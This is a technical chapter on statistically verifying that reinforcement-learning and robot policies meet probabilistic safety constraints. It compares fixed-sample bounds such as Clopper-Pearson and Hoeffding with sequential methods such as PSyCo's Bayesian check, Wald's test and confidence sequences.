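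By the same formula, the upper bound on p after N episodes without a violation is 1 − δ^(1/N). At 95% confidence, this is 13.9% for 20 episodes and 3.0% for 100, so a benchmark that runs 100 episodes per policy can't show that p is at most 1%, even if every episode is safe. Tests on physical robots are often smaller. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey of robot hands, reports that one large team runs 50 trials per task and policy on hardware and 200 in simulation. If no trial failed, the upper bounds would be 5.8% and 1.5%.

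A tester can also allow some violations if they run more episodes. If the test allows up to c violations, N has to be large enough that a policy with p = ε would have c or fewer with probability at most δ. The table shows the required N for ε = 1% and 95% confidence, and the chance that each of two feasible policies would pass.

| Violations allowed | Episodes needed | Chance of passing if p = 0.5% | Chance of passing if p = 0.1% |
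|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 473 | 32% | 92% |
| 2 | 628 | 39% | 97% |

The tester has to choose the number of episodes and the number of violations allowed before testing begins. If the tester starts with 299 episodes and extends the test to 473 after seeing one violation, a policy with a true violation probability of 1% would pass about 7.6% of the time instead of 5%. Checking after every episode would raise that rate further.

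### Clopper-Pearson, Hoeffding and normal bounds

For a fixed N, the standard way to get an upper bound from any count k is the method that Clopper and Pearson published in 1934. The bound is the value of p at which k or fewer violations would have probability exactly δ. In other words, it solves

Σᵢ₌₀ᵏ C(N, i) pⁱ(1 − p)ᴺ⁻ⁱ = δ.

If a policy violates the constraint in k of N independent episodes, the exact (Clopper–Pearson) upper bound on its violation probability at confidence 1 − δ is the 1 − δ quantile of a Beta(k + 1, N − k) distribution. With k = 0, the bound is 1 − δ^(1/N). With one violation in 459 episodes, the 99% bound is about 1.4%, so the test does not show that the policy meets a 1% limit.

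The bound is valid for every p and every N. Statisticians often call the method "exact". *What Are the Odds?* (Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft, 2024) describes that name as slightly misleading, because the true confidence is at least 1 − δ but is higher for many values of p. Software tends to report a two-sided interval, which splits δ between a lower and an upper bound, but only the upper bound matters for passing a policy. A tester who takes it from a two-sided 95% interval is using 97.5% confidence and needs 368 clean episodes instead of 299.

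**Hoeffding's inequality** gives a simpler upper bound:

k/N + √(ln(1/δ)/(2N)).

Hoeffding's inequality is also valid for every p, but the margin it adds to the observed violation rate is the same whether the policy violates the rule in half of all episodes or in none. With ε = δ = 1% and no violations, the bound falls to 1% only after 23,026 episodes, compared with 459 for Clopper-Pearson. The margin is this wide because it has to cover the worst case, p = 50%, where counts vary most from one test to another. When ε is small and no violations occur, Hoeffding's inequality needs about 1/(2ε) times as many episodes as Clopper-Pearson. Theorists like it because it is easy to use in proofs, and *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs* uses a two-sided version to validate its candidates. Clopper-Pearson is the better choice for someone who can run only 459 real episodes.

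**The textbook normal interval** adds a multiple of the estimated standard error to the observed rate. Its upper bound is

k/N + z√((k/N)(1 − k/N)/N),

where z is 2.33 for one-sided 99% confidence. When k = 0, the standard error is also 0, and so is the bound. A policy could therefore pass any limit at any confidence after a single clean episode.

Running more episodes doesn't quickly solve the problem. With one violation in 459 episodes, the 99% normal upper bound is 0.72%, so the policy passes a limit of 1%. But a policy with p = 1% has at most one violation in 459 episodes 5.6% of the time, so the test wrongly passes it more than five times as often as the intended 1%. *MCPA* (2019), which applies these methods to computer programs, found that for small probabilities a nominal 95% normal interval may contain the true value only 10% of the time. For example, when p = 0.1% and N = 100, about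 90% of tests have no violations and give an interval from 0 to 0. The bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the observed outcomes, has the same flaw, since resampling only zeros produces only zeros.

| Method | Confidence guaranteed for every p | Clean episodes needed for ε = δ = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Clopper-Pearson | Yes | 459 |
| Hoeffding | Yes | 23,026 |
| Wilson | No | 536 |
| Normal | No | 1 |

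The Wilson interval is an improved version of the normal interval. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals for small tests of language models and consider Clopper-Pearson too conservative. In their simulations with 100 questions, 95% normal intervals contained the true success rate only 92.5% of the time, while the two recommended methods came close to 95%. But they drew the true rates uniformly between 0 and 1, so these figures are averages over that range, and a method with the right average can still make too many errors at the particular p that matters.

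Their objection also matters little when a test has no violations. The 459-episode Clopper-Pearson test passes a policy with p = 1% in 0.992% of cases, which is close to the permitted 1%. Wilson's upper bound would require 77 more episodes, and a Bayesian bound with a uniform prior on p would require one fewer.

### What model-checking software uses

Statistical model checking is the branch of software verification that estimates the probability of a formal property by simulating many runs. In *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards*, Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024) found that many of the main tools do not use valid confidence intervals by default. They call a method sound if its intervals contain the true value at least as often as claimed, whatever that value is.

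Eight tools estimate a probability from a fixed number of runs, and five of them use a sound method by default. COSMOS and UPPAAL SMC use Clopper-Pearson. C-SMC, Plasma Lab and an earlier version of MODES use the Okamoto bound, which is Hoeffding's inequality applied to probabilities. The other three (FIG, PRISM and SBIP) use Wilson, Student's t and normal intervals, none of which is sound. When the user instead specifies the width of the interval and the tool decides how many runs it needs, only two of ten tools are sound, partly because several check after every run whether the interval is narrow enough to stop.

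Budde and colleagues recommend Clopper-Pearson over Okamoto because it needs fewer runs. To estimate a probability to within one percentage point at 95% confidence, Okamoto needs 18,445 runs and Clopper-Pearson needs at most 9,701. The difference is much smaller than in the zero-violation test because these run counts must be enough even when the true probability is 50%.

The coverage of a confidence interval for a probability, meaning how often the interval contains the true value, can be calculated without an experiment. For a true probability p and N runs, one computes the interval for every possible count k and adds up the probabilities of the counts whose intervals contain p. Budde and colleagues did this for 50 runs and a claimed confidence of 90%. The normal interval's coverage fell below 90% for many values of p, Clopper-Pearson's never did, and Okamoto's stayed above 98%.

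Their experiments on benchmark models estimated expected rewards, which are mathematically the same as expected costs. They computed 95% intervals from 1,000 runs, repeated this 5,000 times for each of 44 cases, and counted how often the interval contained the true mean (its coverage). The normal interval's coverage was below 95% in 31 cases, significantly so in ten, and the lowest figure was 90.8%. Coverage was as low as 72.3% for a method that keeps sampling until the normal interval is narrow enough. Intervals based on Hoeffding's inequality had at least 95% coverage in every case.

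The shortfall can be far worse when a rare outcome dominates the mean. Suppose an episode has a cost of 1,000 with probability 0.1% and 0 otherwise, so the expected cost is 1. In 500 episodes, the costly outcome never occurs about 61% of the time, and the normal interval then runs from 0 to 0. Budde and colleagues measured a coverage of about 39% for a 95% interval in a model of this kind. A tester verifying a limit on expected cost therefore needs a method that accounts for the largest possible cost. Budde and colleagues recommend the Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz inequality, which bounds the entire distribution of costs at once. Its interval is never wider than Hoeffding's, and in their experiments it was typically narrower by a factor of 1.7.

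### Rejecting a feasible policy

The choice of δ limits the chance of passing an infeasible policy, but not the chance of failing a feasible one. The zero-violation test fails feasible policies very often. A policy with p = 0.5%, half the allowed 1%, fails about 90% of the time, since its chance of completing 459 episodes without a violation is 0.995⁴⁵⁹ ≈ 0.10. Giving this policy a 90% chance of passing at the same confidence would require a test of about 3,930 episodes that allows up to 25 violations.

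| True p | Passes 459 episodes with no violations allowed | Passes 3,930 episodes with up to 25 allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 96% | Almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 63% | Almost 100% |
| 0.5% | 10% | 90% |
| 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 2% | 0.01% | Almost 0% |

Both tests have 99% confidence, and the longer one's only advantage is that good policies are more likely to pass it. If we expect a policy's p to be far below the limit, the short test is usually enough. But training under a chance constraint often leaves p close to ε. Belzner and Wirsing's particle task, for example, allows a violation probability of 15% and requires 98% confidence. Twenty-five episodes without a violation would meet that requirement, but a policy with p = 14% would achieve this only about 2% of the time. Giving it a 90% chance of passing would take about 14,000 episodes. It may be less work to train the policy towards a stricter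 limit, so that the test doesn't need to distinguish 14% from 15%.

Failing a test also doesn't show that a policy is infeasible, which would require a lower bound on p above ε. Budde and colleagues therefore give a test three possible results: "yes" if the whole interval is on the safe side of the limit, "no" if it is all on the other side, and "unknown" if it includes the limit. In 459 episodes, it takes at least 11 violations to show with 99% confidence that p is above 1%, so a result of one to ten violations is inconclusive. The tester may still have good reason to keep such a policy out of use, since whoever wants to deploy it normally has the burden of proof, but the failure is not evidence that the training method doesn't work.

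A small pilot run can help with choosing N. If the limit is 1% and the pilot estimate of p is around 0.1%, a test that allows one or two violations will probably be enough, but with an estimate of 0.8% the test will need a very large number of episodes. The pilot episodes shouldn't count towards the final test, because the tester has already seen their results.

### CORE-RL: an acceptance test for sealed policies

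GS, Ravi and colleagues (2026), in *CORE-RL*, designed a test for policies that a company might buy from a vendor as a sealed program that takes observations and returns actions. They tried it on three Safety-Gymnasium tasks. For each task they trained one policy with each of four algorithms: PPO and TRPO, which ignore the safety constraint, and the Lagrangian versions of both. Each policy came from a single training seed, so the results describe these 12 policies and can't rank the algorithms.

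GS and colleagues ran each policy for 10,000 episodes in every test setting. An episode counts as a failure if the robot doesn't complete the task or if its total cost exceeds 100. A policy passes in a setting if the Clopper-Pearson upper bound on its failure probability is at most 5%. The 90% confidence applies to a whole grid of settings at once, so each setting gets an equal share of the permitted 10% error (the Bonferroni correction). These are the results without any added noise:

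| Task | Policy | Task not completed | Cost above 100 | Either | Upper bound | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafetyAnt | PPO | 15.55% | 97.51% | 99.13% | 99.33% | Fail |
| SafetyAnt | PPO-Lagrangian | 1.58% | 79.72% | 80.93% | 81.82% | Fail |
| SafetyAnt | TRPO | 1.46% | 99.78% | 99.88% | 99.94% | Fail |
| SafetyAnt | TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.81% | 0.00% | 0.81% | 1.04% | Pass |
| SafetyCar | PPO | 0.00% | 19.52% | 19.52% | 20.44% | Fail |
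| SafetyCar | PPO-Lagrangian | 10.10% | 3.74% | 13.69% | 14.49% | Fail |
| SafetyCar | TRPO | 0.00% | 19.70% | 19.70% | 20.63% | Fail |
| SafetyCar | TRPO-Lagrangian | 1.64% | 3.00% | 4.60% | 5.10% | Fail |
| SafetyPointGoal | PPO | 0.00% | 10.60% | 10.60% | 11.32% | Fail |
| SafetyPointGoal | PPO-Lagrangian | 5.80% | 2.02% | 7.75% | 8.38% | Fail |
| SafetyPointGoal | TRPO | 0.00% | 12.28% | 12.28% | 13.05% | Fail |
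| SafetyPointGoal | TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.80% | 2.09% | 2.87% | 3.28% | Pass |

TRPO-Lagrangian on SafetyCar failed in 4.60% of episodes, which is below the 5% limit, but the policy did not pass because its upper bound was 5.10%. The correction for testing nine settings pushed the bound above the limit. If GS and colleagues had tested only the noise-free setting at 90% confidence, the same 460 failures would have given a bound of about 4.9%, and the policy would have passed. It would also pass a corrected test of about 16,000 episodes with the same failure rate. Its true failure probability may well be below 5%, but the evidence is not strong enough to show this at the required confidence.

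Counting task failures together with safety violations also contributed to the rejection. The policy's violation rate was 3.00%, with an upper bound of 3.41%, well within the limit. If only violations had been counted, five of the 12 policies would have passed instead of two.

GS and colleagues combine constraint violations and task failures into one rate so that a policy can't pass by ending its episodes early or doing nothing. In their SafetyAnt results, the TRPO policy went over the cost limit in 99.78% of episodes without noise. When they added Gaussian noise to its observations, at 5% of each variable's range, violations fell to 0.00% and task failures rose to 93.56%, presumably because the robot fell over before it could run too fast. Judged on violations alone, the policy would have seemed perfectly safe under noise. Readers still need the violation column to estimate p, because an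 upper bound on the combined rate is also a valid upper bound on p but may be much too high.

The Gaussian and uniform noise grids each have nine settings, with noise of 0, 5% or 10% of the range on the actions, the observations or both. A third grid uses bounded adversarial disturbances of 0, 3% or 6%. On SafetyCar, GS and colleagues also varied the robot's mass, the friction, the delay before actions take effect and the layout of the arena, in grids of up to 15 settings.

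On SafetyCar, TRPO-Lagrangian tolerated noisy actions but not noisy observations. Gaussian noise of 5% on the observations raised its failure rate to 74%. With the same noise on the actions, the rate was 4.44% and the bound 4.93%, so it passed. It also passed with 10% action noise, at 4.35%, even though it had failed with no noise. The differences between the action-noise and no-noise rates could easily be due to chance, since each rate has a standard error of about 0.2 percentage points, so they don't show that noise makes the robot safer. When p is this close to the limit, which settings pass depends largely on sampling error.

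The delay results look more like a real effect. The policy passed in all six settings with a delay of two or five steps, where its failure rates were between 4.0% and 4.2%. GS and colleagues describe the policy as unreliable under delays, but their detailed results show that it passed in seven of the 12 settings.

**The budget.** The Lagrangian policies trained with a cost limit of 25, but the test counts a violation only above 100. GS and colleagues leave this number to the client, and the results depend heavily on it. For the TRPO-Lagrangian policies, they report the average upper bound over the nine settings with adversarial disturbances:

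| Test budget | SafetyAnt | SafetyCar | SafetyPointGoal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 80% | 46% | 48% |
| 50 | 38% | 22% | 20% |
| 100 | 3.2% | 5.2% | 3.3% |
| 250 | 3.1% | 2.3% | 1.5% |

With a budget of 25, none of the three policies would come close to passing. Without noise, all three had a mean cost of about 29, so they would also narrowly fail the usual benchmark test. The two passes are evidence that failures, including costs above 100, are rare, but not that the policies comply with the limit they trained on.

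CORE-RL also shows how loose Hoeffding's inequality can be for averages. On SafetyPointGoal, TRPO-Lagrangian had a mean reward of 21.7, but the lower bound after 10,000 episodes was −278. The gap between the mean and the bound is proportional to the range of possible rewards, and GS and colleagues had to assume a very wide range.

### What the confidence level promises

A confidence of 99% describes the test rather than the policy. It means that a policy over the limit passes at most 1% of the time, and this worst case applies to a policy just above the limit. A policy with p = 2% passes the 459-episode test only about once in 10,000 attempts.

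As Bowyer and colleagues explain, calculating the probability that this particular policy is feasible requires a Bayesian credible interval, which depends on an assumption about how likely different values of p were before the test. A Clopper-Pearson bound is calculated without that assumption, so it doesn't give this probability.

The confidence guarantee also applies to each bound separately, unless the tester corrects for multiple bounds. *Certified Safety Curation* reports 75 separate Clopper-Pearson bounds, each from 100 episodes, and explicitly makes no joint claim about them. If each had 95% confidence, up to four would be wrong on average.

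### When there are fewer independent episodes than it seems

All of these formulas assume that episodes are independent, meaning that the outcome of one doesn't help predict the outcome of another. GS and colleagues ensured this by resetting the simulator and drawing a new starting state and new noise for every episode. Other tests reuse layouts, objects or random seeds, so their N episodes provide less evidence than N independent episodes would.

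Suppose a tester runs 459 episodes in 51 arena layouts, nine in each, and sees no violations. If the policy and simulator are deterministic and the layout fixes everything else, the nine episodes in each layout are identical. The test then has only 51 independent results, so its 99% upper confidence bound on the violation probability is 8.6% instead of 1%.

Usually some randomness remains, and the truth lies somewhere in between. With m episodes per layout and a correlation ρ between the outcomes of two episodes in the same layout, the effective number of episodes is roughly

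N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

With m = 9 and ρ = 0.5, the 459 episodes provide about as much information as 92 independent ones, which gives a bound of about 5%. This is only a rough guide, and ρ cannot be estimated from a test without violations. Counting each layout as one trial, which fails if any of its episodes has a violation, gives a valid bound however strong the correlation is, provided that the layouts are drawn independently.

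The right unit to count depends on the claim. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* points out that for claims about objects a robot has never seen, the sample size is the number of objects tested. If success depends entirely on the object, five hundred successful grasps of ten objects support such a claim no better than ten successful trials, which give a 95% upper confidence bound of 26% on the failure rate. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a benchmark of industrial robot tasks, has robots do one job after another without a reset. Since each job starts from the state the last one left, it recommends treating the whole run as the unit or modelling the dependence between jobs. *Physical AI* (2026) notes that trials on real hardware may also be correlated because they share a set-up or an operator.

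A fixed list of starting states raises a related problem. *Beyond Reconstruction* (2026) tests robot policies on LIBERO, a benchmark with 50 fixed starting states per task, and its general method for estimating uncertainty resamples episodes as if they were independent. That is reasonable if the 50 states are a random sample of the situations of interest. But running the list ten times would give 500 episodes from the same 50 starting states.

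Statistical corrections for clustering can fail in small tests. In Bowyer and colleagues' simulations of clustered questions, methods that ignored the clusters produced intervals that were too narrow, and so did the usual correction to the standard error when there was little data. Only a Bayesian model of the clusters had the right coverage at every sample size they tried. In a simulator, it is much easier to avoid clustering by generating a new layout for every episode.

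## Testing until confident: Bayesian and sequential verification

The tests described so far fix the number of episodes in advance, which can waste a lot of simulation. If a policy violates the rule in four of its first five episodes, there is little point in running another 454. A policy far safer than the limit may also be recognizable early. A sequential test lets the tester look at the results after every episode and stop once they are clear enough. But each look gives a bad policy another chance to pass by luck, so the test has to limit the total chance of error across all the looks.

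PSyCo, the method used for the grid robot and the particle task, is a good case to study because its stopping rule is simple enough to check by hand.

### How PSyCo verifies a policy

Requirements in PSyCo (Policy Synthesis under probabilistic Constraints) include both an allowed violation probability and a confidence. For the particle task, these are ε = 0.15 and 0.98. Belzner and Wirsing define the confidence as a limit on verification errors, so 0.98 means that the false positive and false negative rates must both be at most 2%.

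To verify a policy, PSyCo uses Bayesian model checking, which Zuliani, Platzer and Clarke (2013), in *Bayesian Statistical Model Checking with Application to Stateflow/Simulink Verification*, had applied to models of control systems. A Bayesian describes uncertainty about p with a probability distribution and updates it as results come in. The distribution before any results is the prior, and the updated one is the posterior. The procedure is:

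1. Freeze the policy and start from a uniform prior, which treats every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally plausible.
2. Run an episode and record whether it had a violation.
3. After n episodes with k violations, the posterior is a Beta(k + 1, n − k + 1) distribution. Compute c, the share of it that lies at or below ε.
4. Pass the policy if c is at least 1 − δ, fail it if c is at most δ, and otherwise run another episode.

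With ε = 0.15, c starts at 15%, because 15% of the uniform prior lies below the limit. As long as there are no violations, c = 1 − 0.85ⁿ⁺¹ after n episodes. This is 83% after ten episodes and 97.98% after 23, just short of the requirement. After 24 it is 98.28%, and the policy passes. A policy with one violation can pass after 36 episodes, and one with two violations after 47. A policy that has two violations in its first three episodes fails.

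### How SNES uses the confidence in training

PSyCo's learning algorithm is called Safe Neural Evolutionary Strategies (SNES). In each round, it makes 20 slightly altered copies of the policy network and runs each copy for one episode. It then moves the network's weights towards the copies that earned more reward and away from those that incurred more cost. SNES multiplies the reward step by λ and the cost step by 1 − λ, where

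λ = max(0, c − (1 − δ)) / δ.

When δ = 0.02, λ is 0 for any confidence c up to 98%, 0.5 at 99% and close to 1 near 100%. The learner therefore optimizes only for lower cost until c exceeds 98%, and then shifts quickly towards reward.

The weakness is that SNES computes c from counts that run from the start of training, so they combine episodes from thousands of different networks, none of which is exactly the current policy. Suppose violations occurred in 12% of the first 50,000 episodes and 25% of the latest 10,000. The overall rate is 14.2%, and with 60,000 episodes the formula gives a confidence above 99.99% that p is at most 15%. But the current policy is far over the limit, and λ is close to 1, so SNES optimizes almost entirely for reward.

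Belzner and Wirsing list this limitation first. They add that c also influences the next policy, which creates a feedback loop, and warn readers to interpret the training estimates with care. Verification of a frozen policy doesn't have this problem, because all its episodes come from the same policy. Belzner and Wirsing also have no proof that SNES converges and no criterion for when reward is high enough to stop training. Their method only covers episodes of bounded length.

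### What the two experiments found

The experiments are early demonstrations on two toy tasks, with five training runs per setting. The particle task, Particle Dance, uses ε = 0.15, and the grid problem, Obstacle Run, uses ε = 0.10. Both require a confidence of 0.98. Belzner and Wirsing trained for 60,000 episodes on Particle Dance and 20,000 on Obstacle Run. After every 1,000 training episodes, they froze the policy and verified it on up to 1,000 separate episodes, so verification could take as many episodes as training.

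In Obstacle Run, safety and reward hardly conflict, since a robot that reaches the corner quickly has less time to collide with anything. The policies passed easily. Early policies often broke the rule, and their violations stayed in SNES's counts, so confidence was lower during training than in separate verification.

Particle Dance is harder because the agent earns more by staying closer to the particle. Verification confidence rose during training, but SNES could still produce policies that violated the requirement. The cap of 1,000 episodes also leaves many policies near the violation limit undecided, because the stopping rule neither passes nor fails a policy whose observed violation rate at that point is between roughly 13% and 17%.

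In 12 training runs on Particle Dance, Belzner and Wirsing also compared SNES with a version that ignores uncertainty. This version replaces c with the observed share of safe episodes, s, and sets λ = max(0, s − 0.85)/0.15. It was safer than required and earned less reward, while SNES stayed closer to the limit. They present the result as evidence for using confidence in training.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of confidence, however, because the two formulas have different targets. If 87% of 10,000 episodes were safe, SNES would assign a very high probability to the requirement being met and would set λ close to 1. The alternative formula gives λ = 0.13, and it reaches 1 only if every episode is safe. It would therefore favour extra safety even if the probability of a safe episode were known exactly.

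### What early stopping does to the error rate

Consider a policy with p = 15.1%, which is just over the limit and should pass at most 2% of the time. It completes 24 episodes without a violation 1.97% of the time, so the first opportunity to pass uses up almost the whole allowance. If it has a violation in those episodes, the test continues and it gets more opportunities:

| Episodes | Violations | Chance of passing at this point | Total chance so far |
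|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 0 | 1.97% | 1.97% |
| 36 | 1 | 1.18% | 3.14% |
| 47 | 2 | 0.81% | 3.95% |

The false-acceptance rate is already about twice the promised 2% after 47 episodes, and more than a hundred further opportunities for false acceptance before the 1,000-episode cap add to it. Without a cap, the rate would climb much higher for policies barely over the limit, because random variation would eventually carry the count across one of the two boundaries, and the true p would have little influence on which one.

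The guarantee about false negatives fails even sooner. PSyCo rejects a policy with at least two violations in its first three episodes, which happens to a feasible policy 5.3% of the time if p = 14% and 2.8% of the time if p = 10%.

Ordinary confidence intervals have the same problem when a tester recomputes them after each episode, as Budde and colleagues found for Clopper-Pearson. *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues, 2026) proves a stronger result for a broad class of intervals that includes Clopper-Pearson and Hoeffding. For some true probabilities and all small enough δ, an interval recomputed forever is certain to exclude the true value at some point. The paper also reviews seven earlier methods that alternate between sampling and computing bounds, six of which reuse the full confidence at every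 check, which invalidates their correctness proofs.

### The Bayesian reply, and its prior

A Bayesian can answer that c is meant to limit the share of infeasible policies among those that pass, not the error rate at one particular p. If each policy's p really is drawn from the uniform prior, 1.7% of the policies that pass after 24 clean episodes are infeasible. Under that assumption, at most 2% of all passing policies are infeasible, however often the tester looks, because the test passes a policy only when the posterior puts at most 2% probability above the limit.

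This argument is correct, and the policy with p = 15.1% doesn't contradict it. Under a uniform prior, only 1% of policies have a p between 15% and 16%, so frequent errors on them barely affect the average. Most infeasible policies are far worse and almost never pass. But a guarantee about the average policy is weaker than PSyCo's requirement, which limits the rates of false positives and false negatives. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, similarly reports that Bayes factors, which measure how strongly data favour one hypothesis over another, are unaffected by stopping rules only under specific conditions on the prior and the hypotheses.

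The guarantee also depends on whether the prior describes the policies that people submit for testing. In Particle Dance it doesn't, because SNES pushes p towards the limit. Suppose half the submitted policies have p = 14% and half have p = 16%. Those with p = 14% complete 24 clean episodes 2.7% of the time, and those with p = 16% do so 1.5% of the time. About 36% of the policies that pass at that point are therefore infeasible, compared with the 1.7% implied by the posterior.

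The uniform prior depends on an arbitrary choice of episode length, so it is not neutral. If the violation probability p is uniform for 50-step episodes, there is a 15% chance that it is at most 0.15. If an episode instead consists of two such runs with independent outcomes, its violation probability is at most 0.15 only when p is at most 0.078, so the chance of feasibility falls to 7.8%. A uniform prior on the violation probability of the longer episodes would have put that chance at 15%.

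More optimistic priors can make the test very weak. A Beta(1, 19) prior has a mean of 5%, which may seem reasonable for a policy trained to be safe. With this prior, PSyCo's rule would pass a policy after six clean episodes, and a policy with p = 15.1% has six clean episodes in a row 37% of the time.

The uniform prior does little harm when p is far from the limit, as in Obstacle Run, because most reasonable priors then lead to the same decision after a few hundred episodes. When p is near the limit, a tester who wants a Bayesian answer needs a better source for the prior, such as measured violation rates of earlier policies from the same training method. Otherwise it is safer to use a test whose stated error rate holds for every p.

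### Wald's sequential probability ratio test

*Statistical Model Checking* (Legay and Delahaye, 2010) points out that a tester can end any fixed plan early once the remaining episodes can't change its result. For example, a test that requires 25 clean episodes can end at the first violation, since the policy has already failed.

The sequential probability ratio test, which Wald (1945), in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, introduced, saves more. The tester chooses two violation probabilities: an upper value p₁ that is too high, and a lower value p₀ that is clearly acceptable. After n episodes with k violations, the likelihood ratio compares how well the two values explain the results:

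L = [p₀ᵏ(1 − p₀)ⁿ⁻ᵏ] / [p₁ᵏ(1 − p₁)ⁿ⁻ᵏ].

Let δ be the accepted chance of passing a policy with p = p₁, and β the accepted chance of failing one with p = p₀. The tester passes the policy when L reaches (1 − β)/δ, fails it when L falls to β/(1 − δ), and otherwise continues. (Legay and Delahaye's overview attaches the two decisions to the wrong thresholds, so it is best not to copy the rule from there.)

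For PSyCo's requirement, one could choose p₁ = 15%, p₀ = 5% and δ = β = 2%. L starts at 1. Each clean episode multiplies it by 0.95/0.85, or about 1.12, and each violation divides it by 3. The policy passes once L reaches 49 and fails once L falls to 1/49. It passes if the first 35 episodes are all clean and fails if the first four all contain violations. Each violation takes about ten clean episodes to offset.

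Wald's thresholds are slightly approximate and guarantee a false-acceptance rate of at most δ/(1 − β), which is 2.04% here. Error rates tend to be smaller in practice. In an example that Legay and Delahaye cite, 10,000 simulated tests with nominal error rates of 20% and 10% had actual rates of 17.5% and 8.2%. A tester who wants a strict 2% limit can raise the passing threshold to 1/δ = 50, which increases the required number of clean episodes to 36.

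Wald's test mainly helps with good policies that sometimes have violations. A policy with p = 5% passes the fixed 25-episode test only 28% of the time, but it passes Wald's test about 98% of the time, after an average of roughly 75 episodes. A fixed test with the same two error rates would need close to 150 episodes. For a policy with p = 1%, Wald's test takes about 40 episodes on average.

**The indifference region.** Values between p₀ and p₁ form the indifference region, where the tester accepts either result. A policy with p = 14% is feasible, but it would pass the test above only about 4% of the time. Raising p₀ to 10% would give more of the feasible policies a good chance of passing, but the test would need more episodes. A pass would then require 69 clean episodes, and a policy with p = 10% would need about 340 episodes on average, compared with more than 700 in a fixed test.

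The position of the indifference region matters at least as much as its width. In model checking, the region is usually centred on the limit, for example from 10% to 20% when the limit is 15%. The 2% error rate then applies only to policies with p of at least 20%, and an infeasible policy with p = 16% passes about a quarter of the time. Budde and colleagues therefore call the test sound only if the user counts the indifference region as permitted error. For a safety limit, the upper end of the region should be ε.

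An individual test can still run for a long time when p lies inside the region, although it ends with probability 1. A tester with a limited budget can set a maximum number of episodes in advance and treat an unfinished test as inconclusive. This can't increase the false-acceptance rate, because it only removes opportunities to pass.

### Confidence sequences

Wald's test gives a decision about two chosen values, but a tester may also want an upper bound on p that stays valid however often they check it. A confidence sequence is a series of bounds U₁, U₂, U₃ and so on, one for each number of episodes, with

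P(p ≤ Uₙ for every n) ≥ 1 − δ.

An ordinary confidence bound holds with the stated confidence at each sample size n taken separately, but not at all sample sizes together. A confidence sequence covers every n at once, so the tester can stop at any time, for any reason, and the latest bound still holds with the stated confidence.

The simplest construction divides δ among the checks. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026), which concerns experiments on the inner workings of neural networks, applies Hoeffding's inequality at each check, with an error allowance of 6δ/(π²n²) for the nth. These allowances add up to δ because 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … = π²/6. The proof is one line long, but the bound is very loose. For ε = 0.15 and δ = 0.02, the bound falls below the limit only after 378 clean episodes, compared with 25 in a fixed Clopper-Pearson test.

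Checking less often helps a lot. Kueffner and colleagues analyse schedules in which the tester applies an ordinary confidence interval only at sample sizes chosen in advance. Suppose the tester checks after 28 episodes, then after 56, 112 and so on, doubling each time, and uses Clopper-Pearson with the allowance 6δ/(π²i²) at the ith check. A policy without violations passes at the first check, after only three more episodes than in the fixed test. With one violation, it can still pass at 56. But a policy that narrowly misses passing at one check has to wait for the next.

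Other confidence sequences allow a check after every episode without splitting δ. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* explains the idea as a bet. A gambler starts with one unit of money and bets on the outcome of each episode, at odds that would be fair if p were q. If p is q, the gambler can't expect to make money, and by Ville's inequality the chance of ever reaching 1/δ units is at most δ. So if the gambler's money reaches 1/δ units, the tester can rule out q. The values of q that haven't been ruled out form the confidence sequence.

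Kueffner and colleagues describe a version in which the gambler predicts each episode from a Beta distribution updated with the earlier ones. If it starts from a uniform distribution, the winnings after n episodes with k violations simplify to

M(q) = 1 / [(n + 1) · C(n, k) · qᵏ(1 − q)ⁿ⁻ᵏ].

This test uses the same Beta distribution as PSyCo, but its false-acceptance guarantee holds for every p. The uniform distribution only determines how the gambler bets, so a poor choice slows the test but doesn't affect the guarantee. To rule out a p of 15% or more with 98% confidence, M(0.15) has to reach 50 while the observed violation rate is below 15%. That takes 49 episodes with no violations, or 65 with one. PSyCo's rule needs 24 and 36, respectively.

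Wald's likelihood ratio is also a bet of this kind, in which the gambler assumes throughout that p = p₀. *Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs* (2026) notes that the two tests are equivalent if Wald's has no lower threshold. The gambler who learns from the data doesn't need to assume a value for p, but usually wins more slowly than one who guessed p₀ correctly.

| Rule for ε = 0.15, δ = 0.02 | Clean episodes needed to pass | False passes at most 2% for every p above 15% |
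|---|---|---|
| PSyCo | 24 | No |
| Clopper-Pearson, one look at a fixed N | 25 | Yes |
| Clopper-Pearson, looks at 28, 56, 112, … | 28 | Yes |
| Wald, p₀ = 5%, threshold 50 | 36 | Yes |
| Betting with a Beta distribution | 49 | Yes |
| Wald, p₀ = 10%, threshold 50 | 69 | Yes |
| Hoeffding, a look after every episode | 378 | Yes |

The choice of test depends on more than the number of clean episodes, because the fixed 25-episode test rejects many good policies that the other tests would eventually pass. When simulation takes little time or compute, a large fixed test is the easiest to carry out and explain. Sequential tests are most useful when each episode takes a person's time or wears out a robot.

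Kueffner and colleagues report that their software needs on average 50 times fewer samples than the previous best. A tester with one frozen policy shouldn't expect a similar gain, because their software solves a different problem: it learns the transition probabilities of a whole decision process and finds the best strategy. The figure also includes savings from a new way of combining sampling with computation.

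### Comparing robot policies with fewer trials

Robotics researchers have recently adopted sequential tests to decide whether a new policy is better than an old one. Someone has to reset the scene after every trial on a real robot, and many studies run only 10 to 60 trials per policy. In *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025) warn that researchers who add trials after an unclear result and then repeat an ordinary test lose control of the error rate. Their simulations confirm this for Barnard's test, a standard way to compare two success rates.

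STEP requires the evaluator to choose a maximum number of trials in advance. It divides the permitted error equally among those trials and calculates, for each possible pair of success counts, whether the evaluator can stop. Because it uses exact probabilities and a known maximum, it wastes less of the permitted error than methods that remain valid for any number of trials.

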